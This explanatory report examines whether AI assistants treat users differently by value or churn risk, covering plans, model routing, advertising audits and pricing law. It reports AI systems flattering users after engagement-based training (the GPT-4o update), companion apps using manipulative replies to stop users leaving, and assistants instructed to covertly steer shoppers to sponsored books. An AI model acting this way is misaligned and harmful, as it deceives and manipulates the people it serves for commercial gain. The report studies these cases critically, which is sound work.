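The best-documented case of user feedback making a major assistant worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

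Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

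Return visits were also part of the decision, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that people who tried this version were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the version the company restored was also fairly sycophantic.

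The update went to everyone, so it was not differential treatment. It shows how metrics can reward bad behaviour in a real product, but not that they made ChatGPT distinguish between users. One small hint that they might have is OpenAI's finding that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so two people might have received different amounts of flattery depending on what ChatGPT had stored about them. OpenAI had no evidence that memory did this in general.

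Some users were much more at risk than others, though. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, a company that measures success by daily visits would treat their heavy use as a good result.

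The commercial pressure continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with people. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

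### When a user says goodbye

A company that wanted to respond to churn risk would need to notice signs that a user was leaving. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, get a very clear sign when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps reacted to goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now".

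In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative (43% in an earlier version of the paper). The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the character would suffer if left alone, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, is a mental wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

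To test whether the tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60. They stayed mainly out of curiosity, and they didn't enjoy it more. In a second experiment, the tactic worked just as well after a five-minute chat.

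The audit can't show why the apps behaved like this. Training on engagement could have caused it, but so could a company's instructions or the characters, some of which users had written. The contrast with Flourish suggests that the business model matters, but one app with a different purpose is weak evidence.

Leaving a chat is different from cancelling a subscription, and the study didn't test whether any app used a churn score or treated some users' goodbyes differently from others'. But the most engaged users probably see the manipulative reply most often. In real conversations with other chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found that people were more likely to say goodbye the longer they had been chatting, and those who close the app without saying goodbye never see the reply.

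### From reactions to customer value

A company could treat users differently according to their value only if it included that value in its metrics or its product. This table separates what companies are known to have done from what they could do.

| Route to unequal treatment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding replies that users react well to | Documented | Han and colleagues; OpenAI |
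| Choosing versions by how much people use them or come back | Documented | Nie and colleagues; Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Choosing training data with heavy users' retention in mind | Documented | Nie and colleagues |
| Learning to target a small group through feedback | Shown only in simulation | Williams and colleagues |
| Giving more weight to the reactions of users who pay more | Hypothetical | None |
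| Choosing versions by retention among valuable customers | Hypothetical | None |
| Allocating computation by lifetime value | Hypothetical | None |

Of the documented practices, the one in the third row comes closest to customer value. When Nie and colleagues selected conversations for training, they balanced short and long ones, partly to help retain "power users". They looked at how long people chatted, not how much money they brought in.

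Giving more weight to users who pay more could change which version of an assistant a company releases. Suppose a new version makes the 10% of users on an expensive plan 6 points more satisfied and everyone else 1 point less satisfied. If the company counts every user equally, average satisfaction falls by 0.3 points and it rejects the version. If it weights users by revenue, and those on the expensive plan pay ten times as much as the others, the weighted average rises by 2.7 points and it releases the version.

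This kind of weighting matters most when the assistant has to compromise between users. If it could adapt perfectly to each person, counting someone's approval ten times wouldn't change which answer they liked best. The people most likely to lose out are those the assistant can't tell apart from big spenders but who want something different.

A company could also break down the results of an A/B test by type of customer. It might release a version to everyone because that version kept valuable subscribers who were likely to leave, even if other people got worse answers. Or it might give each group the version that best retained that group, deliberately treating users differently. If the company compared many groups, some of the apparent gains would be due to chance and wouldn't benefit even the company.

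A company could allocate computation by lifetime value without changing the model. The subscriber in the earlier example brings in $20 a month after costs and has a 5% chance of leaving each month, and so is worth $400. If better answers cost an extra $3 a month and cut the chance of leaving to 4%, the subscriber becomes worth $17 / 0.04 = $425, and the extra computation pays for itself. If they cut it only to 4.5%, the subscriber is worth $378, and the company would make more money without the extra computation. Two people with the same value and the same churn risk could therefore get different answers because better answers would do more to keep one of them subscribed.

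### What might prevent it

Companies usually look at averages, and an ordinary average gives each rating the same weight regardless of the customer's wealth or spending, though someone who rates more answers has more influence. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary feedback training teaches assistants to favour valuable customers, but averaging doesn't protect small groups. In the first example, the assistant that flattered the 5% had the higher average, and an A/B test with about 3,700 independent ratings per version would have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. But an A/B test only helps a company choose between complete versions, so it is much less likely than training to produce an elaborate strategy by itself.

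Metrics are also hard to optimise without making the product worse in some obvious way. Nie and colleagues trained one version too aggressively, and although it did much better on their scoring model, people who used it chatted less than before. The team decided that predictions of users' reactions were too unreliable to serve as a direct reward, and used them only to help select training examples. Han and colleagues would like to train for retention in future, but warn that it is difficult to predict from individual replies.

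If flattery eventually drives people away, a company that measures long-term retention has a reason to stop it. Flattery that doubled a subscriber's monthly chance of leaving would halve their lifetime value, however many thumbs-up it earned. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Whether this helps depends on how long the company measures retention. The flattering version of GPT-4o also did better on daily return visits, so measuring retention over a few days or weeks would have favoured it.

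Even satisfaction measured over several years could mislead a company if the assistant changes what people want. Gârbacea warns that personalised assistants could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially useful directions while seeming only to follow them. Someone who has grown used to constant praise may be sincerely satisfied with it.

A company also has its reputation to consider. User complaints helped get the GPT-4o update withdrawn within days. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people read a companion's reply to a goodbye and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and only 43 after the reply that promised one more thing, which had kept people chatting longest. Fear of losing customers would therefore discourage the crudest tactic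 more than the most effective one.

People can defend themselves against manipulation when they notice it. *The Prompt*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute announcement of a 2026 talk by De Freitas, reports that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they sensed an intention to manipulate them. This defence works better when everyone gets the same treatment, because users can compare their experiences and complain together, as they did about GPT-4o. In the simulation where 2% of users were vulnerable, the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about, and the 2% approved of the harmful advice.

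## Whether plans, routing and advertising divide users in practice

Companies already give different users of the same assistant different service. Some differences are listed with the price of each plan, while others depend on what software predicts about a person's age, state of mind or intentions. ChatGPT is the best-documented case, because OpenAI has published a lot about how it works and now sells advertising in it. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that ChatGPT or any other major assistant changes its answers according to a user's predicted value or likelihood of leaving.

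These are the main differences that OpenAI has disclosed since August 2025:

| What divides users | What the system looks at | What changes | What the user can see or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Payment | Model, limits and advertising | Read the pricing and help pages |
| Router for hard questions | The request and conversation | How much the model reasons | Ask for more reasoning |
| Router for distress | Signs of acute distress | Which model answers | Ask ChatGPT which model is active |
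| Age prediction | Account details and behaviour | Rules on sensitive content, and whether advertisements appear | Prove their age |
| Cybersecurity checks | Signs of risky requests | Which model answers | Verify their identity |
| Advertising system | The chat, location and, with personalisation on, past chats | Which advertisement appears | See a label and ask why it appeared |

### What a subscription changes

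In August 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), free accounts could use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. That month OpenAI also gave free and Go users unlimited text chats, but kept separate limits on images and uploaded files. For ordinary questions, free users are therefore now limited more by which model they can use than by how many messages they can send.

Go costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* explains that Go mainly adds capacity, while the more expensive Plus plan adds a stronger model. When GPT-6 arrived in October, Free and Go users again both got the smaller version. Go subscribers can create more images and upload more files than free users, but their text answers come from the same model.

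ChatGPT's voice feature varies by plan in both model quality and time allowed. Since September 2026, OpenAI has given Go and Plus subscribers the same limit of three hours a day, but Go subscribers talk to a "mini" model and Plus subscribers to the full one. The $100 Pro plan allows 15 hours, and the $200 one has no limit. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* also lists a $500 plan, the only one of the three Pro plans with the "Ultrafast" versions of the company's models.

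Some limits are easy to miss even when a company publishes them. In January 2026 Willison noticed that ChatGPT's pricing page listed different context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) by plan. Free users had 16,000 tokens, Go and Plus subscribers 32,000, and Pro subscribers 128,000. The page had shown these differences since at least September 2025, but Willison, who writes about these products constantly, had assumed that ChatGPT offered the model's full 400,000. A 20,000-word contract takes up roughly 27,000 tokens, so it would have fitted into the Plus window but not the free one.

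People on the same plan can also get different default models. When OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to ChatGPT Work in October 2026, it said that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra as a default where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement how it chose which users would see Terra. This could easily be a gradual release or a random experiment. Users can also pick a model themselves, although many people never change a default.

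A plan shows what a customer has bought but reveals fairly little about what the company expects from them in future. A Plus subscriber who is about to cancel is entitled to the same models and limits as one who will stay for ten years. Differences between plans are therefore not evidence that a company sorts people by lifetime value.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a router that chose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it kept training the router on which answers people preferred, how often answers were correct, and when users switched models themselves. None of these signals measures a customer's value, but paying users had more models to switch between, so their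 habits may have influenced the router more than free users' habits did.

The router could noticeably affect quality. It broke for part of its first day, and Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model automatically. They got the quick model by default and had to select reasoning themselves, while people on more expensive plans kept automatic switching. OpenAI still describes a "Think" option that free users open from a menu. The router used to assess how hard a question was, so a free user who doesn't realise that their tax question is hard may now get a hasty answer.

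OpenAI began another kind of routing in September 2025. If its system detects signs of acute distress, it can send a message to a reasoning model even if the user picked a different model. Many users noticed a change in tone and complained that they had not chosen it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. This routing depends on what a person has written, so two people who send the same words in the same conversation should get the same treatment.

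Outside testers can't confirm which model ChatGPT is using by asking it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined the version available without logging in, which doesn't display the model's name. When they asked, it named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they couldn't verify this.

### Predicted ages and identity checks

ChatGPT's age prediction is the clearest deployed case of an assistant changing its answers based on the company's guess about the user. OpenAI announced it for consumer accounts in January 2026. ChatGPT applies stricter rules to subjects such as graphic violence, sexual role-play and extreme dieting if the system estimates that the user is under 18 or if the estimate is uncertain. Adults it misjudges can restore full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

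OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the inputs as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they use it, their usage over time and the general topics they discuss. Much the same data would help predict which customers will cancel. OpenAI already has a system, built to protect teenagers, that makes a prediction from a customer's behaviour and changes the answers accordingly. The overlap shows that a company would face no great technical obstacle to predicting cancellations too, but it is not evidence that OpenAI does so.

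The same age prediction affects advertising, since OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets more restricted answers and sees no ads.

Checks on dangerous capabilities work differently because a user's request usually triggers them. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced "Trusted Access for Cyber", a programme for people who use its models in computer security. If the company's systems detected signs of risky activity, they could send requests meant for its strongest coding model to an older one. Users who verified their identity could regain access. Since 2025 the company has also asked some organisations to verify themselves with government identification before using certain advanced models through its API. A security researcher without suitable documents could therefore get less help than a colleague who sends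 the same request, because of the risk to other people and regardless of how much either of them spends.

### A fault that kept hitting the same people

A routing fault at Anthropic in August 2025 unintentionally gave some people worse answers repeatedly. The company explained in a postmortem the following month that some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 had gone to servers it was preparing for a version with a much longer context window. The fault affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

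The errors affected some users more than others because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages, and 1% of all the messages are misrouted and get bad answers. If each message is misrouted independently at random, about 63 people get at least one bad answer, but only about two get more than three. If routing is completely sticky, so that each person's messages all go the same way, one person could get 100 bad answers and the other 99 people none. The average is the same in both cases. A tester who compared the unlucky person's account with somebody else's would find a large gap, could get the same result all afternoon, and might attribute it to the person's name, plan or occupation. To rule this out, a tester needs many accounts of each type and should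 test them again after the routing has had time to change.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Two other faults at around the same time made the problem more confusing. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This commitment is useful but doesn't cover differences based on a customer's value.

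### Who sees advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for adults on the Free and Go plans, and the company promises to keep the more expensive plans free of them. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscription. (Not all of those users see advertisements, so the figure for those who do must be higher.)

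Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation and deep research. According to OpenAI, Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can't do so unless they return to the free plan or upgrade. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* reported in February that Go users had this option too, but OpenAI's own announcement mentioned it only for the free tier.

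A user's plan doesn't explain all of the variation in who sees advertisements. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, released in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, is the first large sock-puppet audit of ChatGPT's advertisements. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the audit in detail. The researchers created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or roughly one advertisement for every 35 conversations. Product questions attracted far more, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite the audit's figure as between 10% and 14% of sessions.

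Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see advertisements, whatever their race. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one fell to 0.98 times what they had been. Over $50,000, that compounds to

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the odds for the richer account are a little over a third of those for the poorer one. Rounding matters a lot here, because the calculation multiplies any error fifty times over. A true figure anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985 would round to 0.98, and those two limits give 0.28 and 0.47. The calculation also assumes that each extra $1,000 has the same proportional effect at every level of income.

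Odds differ from probabilities. Suppose an account from a poorer neighbourhood sees an advertisement in 12% of conversations about products, which is odds of 12 to 88. Multiplying those odds by 0.36 gives an account from a richer neighbourhood a probability of about 4.7%, with rounding limits of 3.7% and 6.0%.

The study is less precise about income than its number of conversations suggests. The conversations came from only 91 accounts, averaging about 1,400 each, and those from the same account share its other peculiarities. In the TikTok audit by Sabri and colleagues, even matched accounts could differ by several percentage points. The researchers found no statistically significant link between race and advertising, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

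The study does not show that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people. The simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversation, or advertisers may have targeted particular places, which OpenAI allows. OpenAI's system also chooses advertisements partly by their predicted outcome. If it predicted that people in some areas would click more often, advertising could vary with income even if the system didn't use income. Advertisers can also upload custom audiences, usually lists of people they already know, but this is a less likely explanation because the simulated accounts were nobody's customers. Some of these tools may not have existed when the researchers collected their data, since OpenAI has added to them quickly.

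The direction of the result is a little surprising, since advertisers often pay more to reach people with money to spend. One possible explanation is that a company hoping to sell subscriptions might show fewer advertisements to the people most likely to upgrade, which would be treatment by predicted value. But OpenAI doesn't list this among the factors it uses, and the audit can't distinguish this explanation from the more ordinary ones.

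The gap in exposure is probably wider among real users than among the simulated accounts, because richer people can more easily afford a plan without advertisements.

### Whether advertisements change the answers

OpenAI has promised since January 2026 that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It runs them on separate systems from the chat model, and by default ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its reply. The advertising system does use the current conversation to choose advertisements, and if the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memories and ChatGPT's personalised replies. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI also promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it, and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

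OpenAI's promise about answers hasn't changed, but its choice of advertisements has become more commercial. In February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant ad would appear first. By October, the company was also considering advertisers' bids.

There is little outside evidence on whether the promise is kept. The audit found that advertisements were clearly separated from the text of the answers, which shows that the labelling works but not that the text is independent. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by a company that sells search-marketing software, found that in 96% of cases the advertiser was not among the sources the answer cited. This counts against the idea that companies get cited simply by buying advertisements, and some of the advertisers in the other 4% of cases would probably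 have been cited anyway. But an answer can recommend a product without citing its maker.

The same study found advertisements on 29% of healthcare prompts, although OpenAI says it doesn't place them near conversations about personal health. Both can be true if most of those prompts were about buying things, such as an electric toothbrush. About one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the prompt's subject, so the users who see the most advertisements are not simply getting more useful suggestions.

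*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't check whether a company has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product. One suspicious answer is weak evidence, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendations often change when the same question is repeated. An auditor could do better than an individual user by sending the same product questions many times from free accounts with and without advertisements, then comparing how often the answers recommend current advertisers. Text questions would suit this test best, since accounts without advertisements also lose some tools. The test would not detect a bias towards advertisers that OpenAI had trained into the model itself, because both sets of accounts would get the same biased answers.

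The simulated flight-booking experiments are a reason to want such a test. Most models favoured sponsors when instructed to in the system prompt, so the independence of ChatGPT's answers depends on OpenAI never giving it a similar instruction. The experiments don't show whether OpenAI has done so.

Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of advertisements. In the spring of 2026, Search Engine Land reported that Google's Gemini had none either, though Google hadn't ruled them out. Google does show advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search service. SE Ranking found them there for 29% of commercial prompts, slightly more than in ChatGPT.

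### What is known about customer value and churn

Some common business practices look like treatment by predicted value but don't affect the assistant's answers. Subscription companies often offer a discount to customers who open the cancellation page. These customers get a better price because they seem likely to leave, but the product stays the same. A discount is also a more obvious way to keep customers than better answers, which someone about to cancel may never notice.

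OpenAI tells its marketing partners whether someone has signed up for the free tier, so that it can promote its own products to that person more effectively. Like nearly every company, OpenAI uses facts about its customers commercially, but this isn't evidence that those facts reach the model or the router.

No leaked instruction, company document, employee's account or outside audit shows a major assistant using a customer score to shape its answers. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a practice would be to be discovered. If a company put churn scores in the text that the model receives, somebody would probably have extracted them by now, as Willison extracted his account details. The New York Times also reported no scores for individual customers after its many interviews with OpenAI employees. But a score that only the router used would be much harder to detect from outside.

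Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a given company does this, and a 30% chance that it would have come out by now if so. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 7%:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

Both starting figures are invented, and the calculation assumes no false reports. If the chance of exposure were 90%, which might be reasonable for a score written openly into the system prompt, the same absence of reports would lower the estimate to about 1%.

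A direct test would need the companies' own records, which may become easier to get in Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, this makes it subject to independent audits and to rules on researchers' access to data.

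## Whether disclosure makes different treatment acceptable

Anyone who reads ChatGPT's help pages can learn about most of the known differences in how it treats its users. Many people would say that this disclosure makes the differences fair, because users have accepted a difference if they know about it before it affects them and can pay for something better or go elsewhere.

Some critics reply that certain differences in treatment are wrong even if a company announces them openly. If a taxi firm charges a passenger more for a ride to hospital because they seem to be having a heart attack, disclosing this doesn't help the passenger, who can't shop around. A shop that gave Black customers worse service would not be excused by putting up a sign saying so. Other critics accept that an informed choice would make different treatment acceptable, but doubt that notices produce one. Experiments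 can test whether they do, but not whether a worse answer would be fair to someone who fully understood the notice.

American policymakers and advocates disagree about prices in much the same way. In September 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) praised a plan by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to make companies disclose when they use personal data to set a price. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the agency should also limit how businesses use the data.

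### What a useful notice would contain

Disclosure most easily justifies weaker service on an advertised cheaper plan. Before paying, buyers need to know which model they will get, what the limits are, and how those limits affect their work. Most people won't know from "16,000 tokens" that the assistant can't read all of a 20,000-word contract. A warning when they upload the contract would be more useful than the number. Someone who can't afford a better plan still has little choice, but with a warning they would at least know to get the contract checked elsewhere.

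A weaker answer given without notice is much harder to fix through disclosure. Suppose a company puts less effort into answers for subscribers who seem unlikely to leave. Those subscribers could not act on a line in the terms of service stating that quality may vary. A useful notice would appear with the answer and read something like "We used a smaller model because we expect you to stay with us anyway. Tap here for our best answer." Most people would tap, and some would cancel, so such disclosure would probably end the practice instead of making it acceptable. The notice also cannot specify what is missing, because telling someone that the answer leaves out a tax relief would supply the missing information.

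Disclosure could do more to make a recommendation acceptable when it is shaped by inferred wealth. The assistant could say that it chose direct flights because the user's emails suggest they can afford them, that the cheapest flight costs $91, and that the user can tell it to ignore their finances. The $91 fare is the most useful detail, since the user can act on it without knowing how the assistant guessed their income. But a notice wouldn't excuse recommending a $601 seat to someone who had asked for the cheapest flight, because the assistant already knew what they wanted.

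### When shoppers know the assistant is selling

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether people notice when an assistant is selling to them and whether a label protects them. The researchers asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive. The software had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", which most participants did not know. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

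| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

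The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. A participant who noticed no bias gets a score of zero.

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so a chat window alone made little difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade people nearly tripled the rate compared with ordinary search, and the five models did not differ significantly. When the assistant hid what it was doing, only 14.6% of people reported any bias, but nearly twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as with the search page.

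The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point. Labels may help somewhat, but they clearly did not bring choices back to the level of ordinary search. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the small gap.

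The assistant's tactics may explain why the labels did so little. Besides praising the sponsored books, it added warnings and caveats to the others or described them flatly, and these two tactics were more strongly associated with success than any form of praise. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. People who see a "Sponsored" label know which book the company wants them to take, but they don't learn from it that the assistant has been unfair to the other four.

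A defender of disclosure could reply that labels are meant to inform people, not to stop them from choosing sponsored books. Someone who saw the label and still liked the book has made an informed choice. The labelled group's low detection score is also ambiguous, because the researchers asked about bias, and a person may notice a "Sponsored" label without thinking the assistant is biased.

But another part of the experiment suggests that the labels left out something people cared about. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept the book. After the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, that share fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book, in all three groups where the assistant had tried to persuade people, including the group that had seen the labels. The explanation itself may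 have put people off, since it described the experiment as a study of manipulation.

The experiment did not test differential treatment. The software chose sponsored books at random, not according to a participant's wealth, spending or chance of leaving, although the assistant often argued that a book suited the person's tastes. The book was also free to the participant, so there was no reason to steer rich people towards expensive ones. Salvi and colleagues expect promotion to work even better when advertisers match products to people. They tested only one cheap product in a single session, and people may be more careful when choosing a mortgage. Their results are also weak evidence about ChatGPT's advertisements, which appear in a separate, labelled space below the answer.

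### A higher price and a worse answer

Suppose Maya lives in New York City and pays $20 a month for an assistant. The company's software predicts that she is very unlikely to cancel. The company could raise her price to $25 while her neighbour pays $20 for the same plan. Or it could keep her price the same and send her questions to a smaller model, which fails to mention a tax relief worth $400. The higher price would cost her $60 a year, much less than the weaker answer, but lawmakers have mostly been writing rules about prices.

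| Rule | Higher price | Weaker answer | Is telling Maya enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if hidden | Probably, if hidden | Usually, but the FTC has left this open |
| New York State disclosure law | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York City ban, not yet in force | Yes | No | No |
| US discrimination laws | Only if a protected trait is the reason | Only if a protected trait is the reason | No |
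| EU data-protection law | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| EU rule on personalised prices | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU unfair-practices law | Yes, if hidden | Probably, if hidden | Usually |
| EU ban on AI that exploits vulnerability | Only in severe cases | Only in severe cases | No |

The last three columns assume that Maya lives wherever the rule applies.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The broadest American rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under it, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

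In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published for comment on 19 August, the FTC explained how it would apply these tests to prices. Where people reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, a company should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for this, and the types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people. It would probably be enough to explain that the company used the customer's earlier purchases on the same account to estimate what they are willing to pay.

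One of the FTC's examples comes close to pricing by churn risk. A ride-hailing company charges someone more because their phone has no competitors' apps, which suggests they won't go elsewhere. In another example, a hotel charges more because it believes the guest is travelling to a funeral. The examples describe pricing without adequate disclosure, and in a footnote the FTC declines to say whether some of these practices would still be unfair if the company fully disclosed them.

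The statement isn't binding, and anoni.net's *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) found no final version as of 14 November. All the statement's examples concern prices, but Section 5 covers any commercial practice, so it could cover Maya's weaker answer. She would reasonably assume that she gets the same model as other people on her plan, and she might well cancel if she knew otherwise. The case for deception would be stronger if the company had publicly promised to optimise answers for the user's benefit. She also couldn't avoid a loss she didn't know about. The FTC would still have to prove that the company treated her differently, which would probably require the company's records.

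The FTC can demand records without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In 2024 it demanded them from eight firms that advertised tools for setting individual prices, including Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase. According to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), the agency ordered nine more companies in October 2026 to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. The nine were three airlines, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. None of them is a major developer of AI assistants, and the orders don't cover the quality of answers.

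### New York's notice and the bans that followed

New York State has required businesses to disclose personalised prices since 10 November 2025. The notice shown with the price must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of $1,000 per violation, according to BCLP's *New York's sweeping algorithmic pricing reforms*, but the attorney general does not have to prove that any particular customer lost money.

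Maya would see this notice beside her $25 price. She wouldn't learn from it that her neighbour pays $20, or that the company charged her more because it expects her to stay. Its wording would be the same if she were getting a discount. The law also exempts some lower prices for existing subscribers, so a company may not have to show the notice with the discount it offers people who try to cancel.

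A notice that told people whether they were paying more would need a baseline price for comparison. According to anoni.net, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, raised this problem in its comments to the FTC and suggested using the retailer's real internal baseline. An AI assistant's answers have no list price to serve as a baseline. A company could instead compare Maya's answer with the one she would have got if the software had ignored her churn score, but it would have to generate both, and running the better model would remove any saving from giving her the worse one.

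In June 2026, New York's legislature decided that a notice was not enough and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop businesses from using data such as income, browsing history or inferred household size to set individual prices (Wilson Sonsini, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it and had not signed it by mid-November. New York City's council passed its own ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Seattle passed one in October, and New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland also have bans (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). New Jersey's covers groceries (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026).

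George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers used to have the advantage of anonymity when a shop set its prices, but businesses now estimate how much they are willing to pay. This is an argument for banning the practice instead of requiring a notice, because shoppers who see a notice learn that they have lost this advantage but don't get it back.

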